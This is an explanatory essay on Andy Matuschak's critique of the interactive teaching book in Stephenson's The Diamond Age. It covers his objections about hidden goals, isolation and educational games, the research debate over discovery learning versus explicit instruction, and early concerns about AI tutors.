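# Andy Matuschak's essay "Exorcising us of the Primer" and what it means for AI tutors

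## What is the Primer, and why did Matuschak write about it?

Andy Matuschak's *Exorcising us of the Primer* (2024) is an essay about the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive teaching book in Neal Stephenson's science fiction novel *The Diamond Age* (1995). The Primer adapts its stories and lessons to the child who owns it, and in the novel a neglected girl who grows up with it becomes a leader. Many people who build educational technology want to build something like the Primer. Matuschak, a researcher and designer who works on software for learning, once wanted to as well. In the essay, he separates what he still admires in the Primer from what he now thinks is unworkable or wrong.

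### The book in the novel

Stephenson sets the story in and around a future Shanghai, where nanotechnology can assemble almost any object and people belong to cultural tribes more than to nations. The most powerful tribe, the neo-Victorians, imitates the manners of the nineteenth century. One of its lords, Alexander Finkle-McGraw, rose from an ordinary family through talent and hard work, then sent his children to the right schools and introduced them to the right people. They grew up without the traits that had made him successful. In *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, a talk to AI researchers, Stephenson (2025) explained that Finkle-McGraw suspects his children never had to overcome obstacles and expects them to raise his granddaughter the same way. He cannot openly interfere, but nobody can object to an educational book, so he commissions one from John Hackworth, an engineer at one of his companies.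 As Coté (2021) recounts in *A Caring Rebellion*, a master's thesis on the novel, Finkle-McGraw wants the girl to lead an "interesting" life, which he thinks requires some subversion.

The Primer resembles a tablet computer. It holds a stock of folk-tale patterns and fits the child's circumstances into them. For its most devoted reader, Nell, it turns her toys into the companions of a heroine called Princess Nell. It can teach a child to read and serve as an encyclopaedia, an atlas, a telescope or a microscope. Software scripts the stories, but the voices come from "ractors", human actors who earn a living by performing interactive stories live over a network.

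Hackworth secretly makes an extra copy of the Primer for his own daughter, Fiona, but a boy named Harv robs him of it and gives it to his sister Nell. Nell is about four and lives in a slum with her mother, who is seldom home, and a series of her mother's abusive boyfriends. A ractor called Miranda performs most of the characters in Nell's copy and becomes something close to a mother to her.

As part of his punishment, Hackworth later has to make a mass-produced version for a large group of Chinese orphan girls, who come to call themselves the Mouse Army. He has much less money for these copies, so he doesn't tailor them to each child and replaces the ractors with an automatic voice. Coté reads this as a contrast between bespoke and mass education, and objects that none of the orphans ever becomes an individual in the novel.

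The same invention therefore has different effects on different children. In his talk, Stephenson said that of the three girls with the original copies, two lose interest after a while and put the book aside, and only Nell acquires what he called close to superhuman abilities. Thirty years on, he was glad he had written it that way. He also said he had been influenced by a techno-utopian mood in the mid-1990s, when many people assumed that giving everyone access to the world's knowledge would release a great deal of human potential.

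### Its hold on technologists

Matuschak writes that most technologists interested in learning, if asked, will say they dream of building the Primer. He cites no survey, but examples are easy to find. Amazon began work on an electronic reader in 2004, and by the end of that year its engineers were calling the project "Fiona", after Hackworth's daughter. *Amazon Tales* (Cader, 2013) took the story from Brad Stone's history of the company. When a consultant proposed the name "Kindle", the team tried and failed to persuade Jeff Bezos to keep "Fiona".

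Others have made building the Primer an explicit goal. In about 2012 a Reddit user told Stephenson that his ultimate goal in life was to make it real, and asked what he should be sure to get right. "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them," Stephenson replied. The programmer Simon Willison, who reposted the exchange in *A tip from Neal Stephenson* (2024), wrote that a lot of people in AI were then taking inspiration from the Primer.

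Academic researchers have also included the Primer in their plans. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Ashok Goel's group built Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant for online courses. Goel (2020), in *AI-Powered Learning*, reported that it had served more than 4,000 students, mostly by answering questions from the course syllabus, such as when an assignment was due. But over the next ten to fifteen years, Goel hoped to merge Jill Watson with VERA, the group's tool for building and simulating scientific models, "along the lines of" the Primer. VERA would supply simulated social experiences, and Jill Watson would tell stories about them.

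Five years later the same group thought the distance was shrinking. Olson, Maiti and Goel (2025), in *The Textbook of Tomorrow*, open with the Primer and credit the progress to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant passages in a set of documents before it answers. Their prototype put a chatbot beside a PDF. Students could ask it about the reading, highlight a passage to get a summary or a simpler explanation, and request quiz questions. Four people tried either this prototype or a version with the chatbot in a separate window, too few to show whether anyone learned more. One of the four never used the chatbot. Answering a reader's questions was the only one of the Primer's many powers that the prototype had in any developed form.

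Both Georgia Tech papers describe the Primer through Nell's success but don't mention the two girls who lost interest or the Mouse Army. Leaving them out is understandable in a paragraph meant to motivate the research, but it makes the Primer look more dependable than it is in the novel.

### From working notes to essay

Matuschak helped build iOS, the iPhone's operating system, at Apple. He then founded and led the research and development lab at Khan Academy, the online teaching organisation. In the podcast interview *Intellectual Exoskeletons*, Walker introduces him as now working independently on "tools for thought", technologies meant to extend what people can think and create. Members of the public pay for this research through the crowdfunding site Patreon.

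Matuschak keeps his working notes on a public website, though he warns visitors in *About these notes* that he writes them mostly for himself. They show the essay taking shape over nearly five years. In a note from a conversation with his collaborator Michael Nielsen on 12 September 2019, Matuschak tried to explain why so many people love the Primer, an idea he already thought unsound. He suspected that its admirers wouldn't really dispute his analysis, but were responding to what happens to Nell because something like it had once happened to them, perhaps during a summer in a machine shop. He thought they treasured that experience and saw the Primer as a way to give it to everyone.

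By July 2023, Matuschak had written *The Primer isn’t a viable enabling environment*, which sets out in about a page most of the objections that the essay later develops. "Enabling environment" is his own term, and he uses it in all his work on the subject. His note *Enabling environment* defines it as an environment that makes the people who take part in it far more able to do what matters to them. They learn a good deal there, but as a by-product of doing something else. One of his examples is Y Combinator, a programme that gives founders of new companies advice, deadlines and contact with one another. Another is Photoshop, which expanded what expert artists could do and also let beginners retouch photographs in ways that had once required rare skill. He thinks schools aim to be enabling environments but often defeat themselves, because their activities serve learning objectives rather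 than a purpose that matters to the student.

Matuschak was criticising an ambition of his own. In *“Primer” is an unsituated framing*, a note last updated in April 2024, he admits that he had often thought of his goal as making "The Primer++". By then the word "primer" bothered him because it suggests shallow preparation for beginners before they are allowed to take part in the real activity, and he wanted people to learn by taking part. While drafting the essay, he considered making the Primer less central and writing about how to spread "high-growth environments" like Y Combinator. He kept discussing the Primer partly because it was close enough to something good to be worth criticising, which he could not say of educational games in general.

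Matuschak published the essay in July 2024, in a series for his patrons. On his overview page, *The Young Lady's Illustrated Primer*, he now calls his older working notes outdated and directs readers to this finished piece. He writes for technologists who know the novel and love its central invention. He says almost nothing about AI, apart from a few lines comparing Miranda's performance with the Mouse Army's machine voice. He gives his views on AI tutors in a companion talk, "How Might We Learn?", from two months earlier.

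### What he wants to keep

Before criticising the Primer, Matuschak asks what makes it so attractive. He takes what he calls a selfish approach, setting aside school curricula and children's moral education to ask what he would want for himself, as a capable and curious adult who wishes to think, learn and create better. Nell's hours with the book remind him of the most rewarding periods of his own life, and whatever produces such periods is worth keeping. Unlike his, hers come nearly all the time and on every subject.

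The test guards against a common fault in educational design, prescribing for other people things the designer would never put up with. But what suits Matuschak may not suit a beginner. He already reads, programs and knows how to pursue an interest, while Nell at four can do none of this. Matuschak finds four qualities that pass the test.

One is immersion, or learning by doing. Nell plants carrots. The Primer shows her how, and reminds her to dig up a sprout every few days to see how it is growing. When she holds the book above the carrot, one of its pages magnifies the root until she can see its fibres, the single-celled organisms clinging to them and the mitochondria inside those organisms. She goes on to examine flies' eyes, bread mould and blood from her pricked finger. Matuschak is interested in the order of events. Teaching in abstract subjects usually begins with theory, and students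 reach the interesting cases later, if at all. Nell examines the carrots before she studies cell division, and she handles iron chains that encode binary digits before she studies Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer. She gets explanations when she needs them and turns to formal books last.

Matuschak changed his mind about the Primer's microscope. In *The Primer doesn’t make experts better at anything*, last updated in July 2023, he wrote that none of the book's instruments was better than those an expert would already own. He thought the Primer could make it easier for children to get started but could not extend the limits of what anyone could do. By his standards this was a serious failing, because he believes that powerful enabling environments usually start from the needs of experts. In the essay, a year later, he writes that the same microscope "makes expert biologists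 much more capable" and praises it as a tool that Nell need never outgrow. He connects it with Nielsen's argument that a tool that extends what experts can do will often help novices too, whereas one designed for teaching is unlikely to change how experts work. His real-world example is the mathematical software Mathematica, whose makers had research on cellular automata in mind and which beginners now use to build intuition.

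Matuschak does not explain the reversal, and neither text cites a scene in which a working biologist uses the Primer. The reversal is also smaller than it might seem, because near the end of the essay he still describes a "primer" as a sequestered lesson, useful only to novices. He has come to admire one instrument inside the book, but he still doesn't see the book as a good place for experts to work.

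Matuschak calls responsiveness, the sense that one's surroundings respond to every move, a rare and precious feeling. He compares it to a stairwell where a hum or a clap sets the whole space ringing. When Nell practises somersaults, the Primer plays back a recording of her movements and points out where her form could improve. It also makes abstract subjects responsive. She learns Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, by redirecting waterways, and punchcard programming by working an organ. In each case she sees the result of her actions almost at once, so she can correct her idea while it is still fresh. Matuschak grants that immediate feedback can crowd out reflection, but in most subjects he would like more such feedback than he can get.

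The Primer also gives Nell confidence. It lets her struggle, often through many attempts at a puzzle, but it never lets her fail for good, and she comes to trust that she can learn whatever it presents. Matuschak feels this confidence in one narrow area, remembering facts. He uses a spaced repetition memory system, which brings each fact back for review at growing intervals so that every recall slows forgetting. Once he has added a fact, he is confident he will keep it, and this makes him want to learn more. He would like to feel as sure about learning any topic or skill.

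In the novel, this assurance depends largely on scaffolding, which is support that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone and is withdrawn as their skill grows. *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classroom simulation software of the same name, lists three elements from the research on scaffolding: the help depends on how the learner is doing, it fades, and responsibility passes gradually to the learner. Nell's reading lessons have all three. At first the book reads aloud to her, then it helps her sound out unfamiliar words, and in the end it leaves her to read the fine print alone. This takes years, while a sequence set in a place called Castle Turing takes her from simple alphabetic codes to Turing machines over days and weeks. When she tries to light a fire, the hints arrive within minutes.

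The last quality Matuschak admires in the Primer is its attention to emotion. His own best periods of learning began in obsession, with a beautiful idea or a community he fell in love with, and he thinks the worst obstacles to intellectual work are often emotional too. The Primer has pictures and myths to enchant Nell, and a professional performer who puts care for her into every line. It spaces out setbacks so that she grows resilient, and her choices move the story forward, so she feels that she is causing it. Matuschak also credits the Primer's makers with recognising that learning changes who a person is, as when someone who studies biology seriously takes on some of a biologist's values and ways of seeing. He wants designers to care about all this as much as the Primer's makers did, though he finds many of their methods patronising and manipulative. For example, Nell feels in control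 of the story, but nobody has told her its purpose.

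## Would the Primer raise an independent thinker?

Matuschak doubts that the Primer could produce the creative, slightly subversive adult that Finkle-McGraw hoped for. It hides its purpose from the child, separates her learning from other people and from anything she is trying to do, and depends on games to hold her interest.

### A purpose that Nell never learns

Nell spends most of her time with the Primer on one long quest, in which she collects keys from twelve "Lands Beyond" that cover different topics. The lands are not specific to her, and she did not choose them. The Primer supports her curiosity when she wants to examine flies' eyes, but Matuschak calls such interests "side quests".

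In a working note, *Nell doesn't know or share the Primer's goals*, Matuschak traces this structure to Nell's ignorance of those goals. Nell opens the book because she likes its puzzles and stories. She can't work with its makers towards their goal because nobody has told her what it is. She also can't have much control over what she does next, because she might choose activities that don't serve that goal. And because the activities serve no purpose of her own, the Primer has to motivate her with fun and stories. Nell learns computer science to solve puzzles, not because she wants to invent something.

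Another note, *The Primer's explicit learning quests teach Nell to delegate her curiosity*, describes how Nell starts an activity when the Primer challenges her to and stops when the Primer moves her on. Matuschak thinks that after years of this, a real child would have learned that it isn't her job to decide what is worth investigating. She would probably reach adulthood with "a weak sense of agency".

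Matuschak argues that posing an interesting problem is a different ability from solving one that someone else has set, and that people develop it by using it. Nell spends her whole intellectual life on problems the Primer has chosen, and the novel never shows her starting a substantial creative project of her own. She therefore gets no practice in the independence Finkle-McGraw wanted from her. The argument depends mostly on the premise that this ability develops through practice, which Matuschak treats as more or less obvious.

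In the novel, original thinking is supposed to begin once the lessons end. When Nell finishes the quests, Hackworth tells her that she will now find the Primer's world boring and must make new worlds for other people. In *The Primer is one big “onboarding” experience*, which takes its title from the business term for getting newcomers started, Matuschak argues that such a sharp break between preparation and life isn't workable. He finds support in the Constable, one of Nell's real-world mentors, who tells her that the Primer will make her highly educated but "will never make you intelligent. That comes from life."

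The Constable's remark shows that Stephenson had thought of the objection, but it isn't evidence that the objection is right, and Nell does become a leader in the same novel. A commenter in *Kids need to get answers from humans who love them* (2024), a discussion of the essay on the community site MetaFilter, compared drawing lessons about education from *The Diamond Age* to learning economics from *Atlas Shrugged*. That comparison applies to the Primer's critics as much as to its admirers, because evidence about whether a childhood of set problems stunts initiative has to come from real children.

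This debate includes little evidence about real children. The historian Molly Worthen, whom Leddy (2026) quotes in *Against gamification*, wrote in The New York Times that students raised on educational apps come to see learning as box-ticking and "leveling up", and panic when they meet open-ended essay questions at university. Matuschak would predict this pattern, but it is one professor's impression, with no comparison group, and those students differ from earlier ones in many ways besides their use of apps.

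*Matt Bateman on agency*, Matuschak's notes on an education writer's ideas, contains an opposing view. Bateman thinks that the competence needed for agency can come from scaffolding, and that persistence first comes from getting "joyfully lost in a task", which describes Nell rather well. He even defends repetition and memorisation, usually considered low in agency, as ways for people to shape themselves intentionally. But to do that, people need some intention of their own, and those shaping Nell have hidden their intentions from her.

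Matuschak once looked for a way to keep the hidden guidance and still encourage curiosity. In *Enacted experiences of intellectual discovery could foster Nell’s curiosity and interest (dubious)*, he imagines that Nell notices a flickering star, zooms in, and finds many moons to explore. An author has made the flicker easy to spot, but she feels she is following her own curiosity, and her reward is an answer and more to investigate. If a wizard rewarded her with a new cloak instead, she would learn to pursue ideas for external rewards. Some months later, Matuschak marked the claims as dubious. Even in the original version, he thought such help would have to fade, because nobody arranges real discoveries in advance and too many staged ones would teach harmful intuitions.

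### Is it wrong to manipulate a child for her own good?

Matuschak would object to the Primer even if it worked. He calls its design immoral because it reflects what the social critic Ivan Illich called "pedagogical hubris", the belief that people can do what God cannot and "manipulate others for their own salvation". Matuschak wouldn't want anyone to manipulate him, so he sees no reason to do it to others.

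One MetaFilter commenter, a parent and educator, replied that this applies an adult concept to minds that are not yet adult. In the commenter's view, very little education happens without somebody manipulating rewards, challenges and incentives. Adults often consent to the same treatment when they want to advance in a career or overcome a limit.

The reply works well as a defence of choosing for a child. A four-year-old can't meaningfully approve a curriculum, and a parent who waited for her consent before teaching her to read would be neglecting her. But the reply is a weaker defence of secrecy, and the moral objection to that remains strong. A teacher can set the tasks and arrange the rewards while still telling the child what they are for, more fully as she grows up. Nell uses the Primer into her teens, and by then her age no longer excuses keeping its purpose from her.

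### Choosing problems and solving them

Matuschak would reverse who is in control, so that learners take "ultimate responsibility for their own agenda" while still getting guidance and support. Stephenson's 2025 talk to AI researchers gives a reason to be cautious about this for beginners, although he wasn't addressing Matuschak. While preparing the talk, he reread Ralph Waldo Emerson's essay "Self-Reliance", hoping to learn how schools might make students rely on their own knowledge instead of on AI. He found that Emerson mostly tells readers to trust the insights that occur to them. Stephenson guessed that Emerson's original readers were already about 99% of the way to intellectual maturity and lacked only confidence. He called the same advice "rubbish" for people who know less and haven't learned to think systematically. He had followed it himself in his early twenties, while writing what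 he considers by far his worst novel.

Something similar is true of choosing what to learn. A child can't take an interest in cell biology before she has encountered it, and if she alone decides what to learn, her choices will depend on what her surroundings offer, which in Nell's flat is almost nothing. Somebody has to put carrots and microscopes in front of her. This suggests that control should pass to the learner gradually, just as other kinds of scaffolding are withdrawn gradually. That is compatible with Matuschak's scheme, which keeps a role for guidance.

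Stephenson thinks independence comes from a stance towards the world, and that Finkle-McGraw had acquired it. Finkle-McGraw was convinced that he had a fighting chance against whatever obstacles came up. In Stephenson's view, people acquire this stance by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, with good mentors and with friends in the same position. He therefore objects that AI solves users' problems, so they never have to recover from a failure, and that its makers treat failure as a malfunction. But he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build AI to make students more self-reliant.

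Stephenson was blunter in *Remarks on AI from NZ*, written for a panel in New Zealand. He quoted the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's warning that every augmentation is also an amputation, and said teachers were reporting that their students used ChatGPT for everything and learned nothing as a result. He proposed supervised exams, with answers handwritten on blank paper. He was relying on conversations among educators, not measurements of what students had learned, and such exams would detect the damage more directly than they would repair it.

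Matuschak worries about who chooses the problem, and Stephenson about who solves it. The Primer chooses Nell's problems but leaves her to struggle with them, so her childhood might well make her self-reliant on Stephenson's account. On Matuschak's, she would be persistent and skilful but wouldn't know what to work on. Someone who picks a project they love and has a chatbot complete it practises choosing problems but not solving them. An independent thinker needs to be able to do both, and practising one doesn't obviously teach the other.

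### Learning apart from other people

The objection about isolation draws on a question Matuschak describes asking people in the companion talk, *How Might We Learn?* (2024), about the most rewarding periods of growth in their lives. They tend to describe a time when they learned a great deal but learning wasn't the point, because they were absorbed in a new company, a research project or some burning curiosity. They also say that the learning worked and stayed with them for years. Nell has no such project. She is collecting keys in a fantasy world whose main aim is her education and, as Matuschak puts it, "waiting for her real life to begin".

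Matuschak thinks pursuing a curiosity passionately can be purpose enough, even if the learning isn't useful, though he most enjoys doing so with or for other people. Philosophy becomes meaningful to him when he argues about it with someone or applies it to a question in his own life. But practical work is not enough by itself. At university he wanted to program 3D games and took a computer graphics course built around projects. A few weeks in, he was writing code for more efficient bump mapping, a way of making flat surfaces look textured. "Those projects weren't my projects," he recalls, and he was implementing mathematics he didn't understand for something he didn't care about.

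Memories like these are a better guide to motivation than to teaching. When people are asked about the most rewarding periods of their lives, they describe the attempts that succeeded and leave out the projects that went nowhere. Matuschak says that those who "just dive in" often hit a wall. The people he asks could also read, count and look things up before they began. He thinks immersion works unaided only when the material is simple enough, relative to what the learner already knows, to pick up along the way, and when the activity keeps reinforcing what matters. A child who can't yet read meets neither condition. She has to learn how letters stand for sounds before print is much use for anything else.

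The memories are still somewhat relevant to Nell, because a small child can have purposes too. She loves the stories, so she has her own reason to learn to read them. The reading lessons may be where the Primer comes closest to what Matuschak wants, even though its makers chose them for her.

The Primer isolates Nell from people as well as from purposes. In Matuschak's account, its characters exist only to manipulate her or be manipulated by her. Miranda reads from a script and can't see how Nell responds. He acknowledges that the girls make real friends at school and elsewhere, but apart from some protective interventions when Nell is young, the Primer has no part in those relationships. Because an AI has scripted the relationship in both cases, he writes that "differences in voice acting hardly seem to matter" between Miranda and the machine voice that the Mouse Army hears.

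This is hard to reconcile with Stephenson's advice on Reddit that children need answers from humans who love them. Several MetaFilter commenters took Stephenson's side. One searched the essay for the word "mother", found nothing, and objected that Miranda had been a mother to Nell through the Primer. Another compared the copies by how much human presence each had. The girl whose copy had one constant performer became a leader, the girl whose performers kept changing burned out, and the girls whose copies had no performer became foot soldiers. This reading fits the novel neatly, but the girls' circumstances also differ in many other ways.

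Matuschak's position is not quite consistent here. Earlier in the essay he admires Miranda's devotion, and if he is right to, replacing her with a machine should lose something. But Miranda doesn't fully meet Stephenson's standard either, since she loves Nell but doesn't decide what the answers are. The script alone can't be what spoils the relationship, because a father who reads a bedtime story also speaks someone else's words, and it matters to the child that he is the one reading. But he can also stop when the child asks a question and answer it himself, which Miranda can't do, and her human voice doesn't make up for that.

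Stephenson has not always said that the Primer needs a person. In *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels* (2024), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether language models amounted to the Primer. Stephenson answered that they supplied one of several elements. Another was a "special relationship between the learner and the object, the book", which he thought somebody would have to create by packaging the technology as a product that a child could pick up and open to the page she needed that day. Eight months later, in his talk to AI researchers, he stressed mentors and friends.

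### Why good teaching games are rare

Many technologists hope to make games so enjoyable that children will play them without noticing that they are learning. Matuschak thinks this can't succeed for most topics, because game designers choose ideas for being fun, beautiful or absorbing. They try dozens, discard most of them, and work out how players will learn what the game demands only after they have found a good one. The puzzle games *Portal* and *The Witness* do teach complex ideas without explicit instruction, but their designers could drop any idea that didn't make a good game, while someone who sets out to teach fractions has to keep fractions in the game.

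If nobody makes children play, a teaching game also has to compete with *Fortnite* and *Stardew Valley*, whose designers had no lesson to deliver. Aiming for profundity or wonder instead of fun doesn't remove this disadvantage, because a profound work is hard to make even when it doesn't also have to teach an abstract topic thoroughly. Matuschak thinks the Primer succeeds despite this only because Nell has so little else in her life. The outcomes Stephenson described fit this explanation, though he didn't offer it. The two girls who lost interest came from comfortable families and presumably had other things to do.

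Matuschak's argument allows for exceptions, since he claims only that a designer can't count on finding a game that teaches any given topic. A parent on MetaFilter praised one such game, DragonBox, which had taught both of their children the rudiments of algebra through a well-ordered series of puzzles, and wondered whether algebra happened to suit this approach. A more ambitious project also came up in the same thread. A company named Primer Labs raised about $170,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for *Code Hero*, a game about programming, and its founder talked of eventually teaching everything. According to a commenter who knew him, the money ran out and the game was poor, though bad management could explain this just as well as the difficulty of designing such a game could.

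The comparison with *Fortnite* is less convincing for schools, where children have to be present anyway and a game only has to be better than a worksheet. But even there, a game can hold a child's attention while teaching very little. The magazine The Argument quotes a report on a single session by one player of Prodigy, a mathematics game that schools use. In about ten minutes of play, he spent less than thirty seconds answering mathematics questions, and when he got one wrong, the game didn't diagnose the mistake.

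The Primer's makers seem to have shared the view of Dojo, a character in one of its stories, who calls a game "a drill that's dressed up in colorful clothing". In *The Primer is fundamentally an educational game*, Matuschak replies that *Journey* is about an emotional experience and *The Witness* is designed not to repeat ideas, so neither is a drill. He grants that much of the fun in some very difficult games comes from slowly becoming good enough to win.

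### Structure for people who already have a purpose

Matuschak does not conclude that people should be left to find their own way. His counterexample is Y Combinator, which, like the Primer, has an agenda. It uses its talks, dinners, office hours and rituals to convey a definite set of ideas and values. But Matuschak writes that the founders aren't "playing founder". They arrive with a company that matters enormously to them, and they find the activities engaging because the activities help them with that company.

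Nielsen made the same point about the Apollo programme in an email that Matuschak includes in *Educational objectives often subvert themselves*. Running Apollo would certainly enable a lot of people, but only as a side effect of getting to the moon. Putting the goal first matters, according to the note, because when a teacher supplies both the purpose and the expertise, students come to depend on the teacher for both. They respond by disengaging or by taking less responsibility for their own thinking.

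Y Combinator is good evidence that heavy structure and independence can go together. It is weaker evidence about how to raise a child, because it admits adults who have already decided to start a company. Their purpose comes from earlier in their lives, the stage Finkle-McGraw was worried about. An equivalent programme for four-year-olds would have to start from purposes they have, such as growing a carrot or finding out what happens next in a story. The Primer does some of this, but it then makes those interests serve its own plan.

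### How readers responded

Early responses to the essay were mostly friendly. Willison recommended it on his blog in July 2024, quoted its passage on the Primer's agenda, and repeated Stephenson's advice for people who might have missed an important lesson in the novel. He didn't mention that the essay's account of Miranda conflicts with that advice. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes agreed "to a large degree", and added that a personal learning environment should engage with reality and give the learner control.

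Readers on MetaFilter were more divided. Some doubted that most educational technologists dream of the Primer. One, who taught in a graduate programme on learning and technology, thought that only one of about seventy students had read any Stephenson, and that this student hadn't read *The Diamond Age*. Another reader wished the essay had spent less time criticising the Primer and more describing the alternative.

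Nobody seems to have published a sustained rebuttal. The most substantial reply, Adrian Hon's *A Thousand Primers, Not Just One* (2024), accepts the case against gamification and extends it. Hon, a game designer, co-created *Zombies, Run!*, an audio adventure for runners that has attracted more than ten million players. He credits its success to how closely it fits running. Players never look at a screen or change their route, and to escape a zombie they speed up by 20% for a minute, whatever their normal pace. He has refused many requests for a cycling version because headphones are dangerous in traffic and cyclists can coast. He says investors prefer points and badges that they can attach to anything.

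Hon disagrees with Matuschak's remedy. Matuschak ends the essay by calling for one general medium to support whatever people care about, and Hon thinks this repeats technologists' habit of finding general solutions more interesting than specific ones. He would rather see a thousand tools for particular activities, which designers could build with existing technology.

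## How much guidance do learners need?

Matuschak's fourth objection is to a belief he finds among the Primer's admirers, that people can learn mainly or entirely by exploring with little guidance. He likes what educators call discovery learning, because people remember insights better when they produce them themselves and because discovery can be thrilling. But he thinks discovery is not enough, and that even Nell doesn't learn by discovery alone.

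### How Nell lights a fire

In one of the Primer's stories, Harv is trying to light a pile of wet logs by striking a rock against the butt of a knife. He tells Nell to start the fire and walks off. She strikes sparks without success until she is close to tears. Then a stray spark lands in some dry grass, which smokes briefly. She experiments and learns that dry yellow grass burns better than green, but her fires still last only seconds. When the wind blows some dry leaves towards her, she sees the fire spread from grass to leaves. A leaf's stem resembles a small twig, so she looks for twigs and finds them under a dead bush. Harv comes back as she approaches with an armful, praises her, and helps her build a bonfire.

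Matuschak quotes this scene and adds comments in brackets. He reads the stray spark as a hint the Primer gives because Nell is frustrated, and the gust of wind as another hint, given after she has failed repeatedly. In his reading, Harv returns because Nell has found the twigs. The quoted passage gives no reasons for these events, but Matuschak's explanations are plausible because software controls the weather in the story.

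Nell therefore gets almost no explanation but a lot of guidance. The Primer sets the problem, detects when she is about to give up and puts the next useful material within reach. She still has to think for herself, since nobody tells her to compare the grasses or to go from leaf stems to twigs. But a child with real wet logs would get no such help. The hints are easy to miss, and a designer who copied the scene without them would leave learners with only the struggle that made Nell cry.

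The Primer also explains things directly. When Nell is young, its characters teach her through stories. Once she can read alone, she studies the books it contains, which usually expand on subjects she first met in an activity, such as the chains in Castle Turing. Matuschak finds it hard to imagine her developing her skills without these books. Even with them, he doesn't find her mastery fully plausible, because the novel mentions no explicit practice outside martial arts and survival skills.

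### Why exploration falls short

Matuschak's reasons come from cognitive psychology. One is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has very little room. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has to keep track of the goal, the materials and everything already tried. In many experiments, people who used all the working memory they could to solve a problem had too little left to learn from it. A learner can therefore complete a task without being able to repeat it.

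People also forget new knowledge quickly when the topic is unfamiliar, unless they have to recall it again. They need practice to use a skill fluently or recognise a pattern without effort. Discovering something once doesn't provide that recall or practice.

His remaining reason concerns abstraction. Concrete activities build intuition, but students who learn an idea only in concrete form often fail to apply it elsewhere. Nell learns Boolean logic by redirecting waterways, and without an explanation she might not recognise the same logic in an electrical circuit. Concrete work also tends to be informal, while most fields depend on precise formal notation, which a learner is unlikely to reinvent.

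Only some of these reasons count against discovery in particular. A student who hears a clear lecture will also forget it, and will be no more fluent without practice. Matuschak acknowledges in his talk that most learning, not only the immersive kind, doesn't include the recall that memory needs. The points about forgetting and practice are therefore reasons to supplement any method of teaching, and only the points about working memory and abstraction favour explanation over exploration.

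### The dispute among researchers

Matuschak refers readers to two reviews. In one, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark grouped discovery, problem-based and inquiry learning as minimally guided methods, and argued that they overload beginners' working memory. Some of their strongest evidence came from experiments with worked examples, in which beginners who studied solved problems usually did better on later problems than beginners who had to solve equivalent ones themselves. This advantage shrinks as people learn more, and can reverse, so the argument applies mainly to novices.

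Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that the grouping was a mistake. They argued that well-designed problem-based and inquiry teaching gives students structured tasks, prompts and explanations when they need them, and that there was evidence it worked. By their standard, the fire-lighting scene is well-supported inquiry. Matuschak's other source, a 2013 review by Hee Seung Lee and John Anderson, covers evidence for both approaches and considers how the results depend on factors such as the learner's prior knowledge.

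A 2011 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues pooled the results of many studies and helps to explain how both sides could find support. People left to discover things unaided generally learned less than people who received explicit instruction. But when they had help such as feedback or scaffolding, they generally learned more than people taught in other ways. The debate continued in 2023, when Ton de Jong and colleagues argued for combining inquiry with direct instruction. Sweller and colleagues replied in 2024, defending explicit instruction for beginners.

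Some of the disagreement is about whether problems or instruction should come first. In "productive failure", students attempt problems before they are taught how to solve them, much as Nell handles the chains before she reads the book. *DIY productive failure* (2019) describes a trial of this method in a large undergraduate biology course, where it improved performance. The comparison was demanding because the other students had short periods of instruction interleaved with practice and support, rather than lectures, in a format the university had refined over several years. The result supports the order used in Castle Turing, at least for university students who get the explanation soon afterwards.

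In his talk, Matuschak says that both camps are right about a lot but wrongly deny what the other has seen. Advocates of discovery care about meaning and emotion but ignore the limits of memory, while advocates of guidance sometimes make learning work in ways that weaken the learner's sense of purpose. He wants to combine the two. The evidence supports his narrower claim that discovery is not enough by itself, but few researchers in this dispute claim that it is. He is really arguing against technologists who have taken that idea from the novel.

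### What Quantum Country measured

Matuschak has his own data on forgetting from *Quantum Country*, a free online introduction to quantum computing that he wrote with Nielsen. The text has spaced repetition built in. Every few minutes, the reader comes to a short set of questions, thinks of each answer and marks whether it was right. A week later, an email invites the reader to a first review, and the next review comes sooner if the reader makes mistakes.

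The first chapter has 112 of these questions and takes most readers about four hours to read. Matuschak reports that with about an hour and a half of practice in total, the median reader could answer more than a hundred of them after going over two months without practice. Each further round of review took about as long as the one before but extended retention by more.

To measure how much readers would forget without practice, he removed nine questions from the chapter for some readers and added them to their review sessions a month later. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30% missed the middle three and about 15% missed the easiest three. A second group practised the nine questions while reading, the next day retried any they had missed, and then did not see them for a month. They did noticeably better, though many still got some wrong. A third group had the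 same practice plus one more round a week after reading, which took less than a minute. At the one-month test, at least 90% of this group answered each question correctly. The extra round also helped the quarter of readers who had struggled most while reading. In the group without practice, most of these struggling readers had forgotten the answers to two-thirds of the questions.

This is good evidence that a little well-timed recall prevents a lot of forgetting. It doesn't help settle whether people should explore or be told, because all three groups read the same explanations. The readers were volunteers who had chosen a difficult subject, marked their own answers and were still doing reviews a month later. In the talk, Matuschak doesn't say how large the groups were or how readers were assigned to them. The questions also test recall, not whether anyone can use quantum computing to do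 something. Matuschak knows the difference from using such systems himself. He suspects he sometimes recognises the wording of a question without thinking about its content, and he can't always tell which piece of knowledge a real problem calls for.

### When a chatbot gives too much help

Critics of discovery learning worry about students who get too little help. A chatbot can give too much, because a student can ask it to do the whole task. Strong evidence on the effects of AI in schools is recent and scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a repository that held more than 800 relevant papers by October 2025, and found that only 20 gave strong causal evidence.

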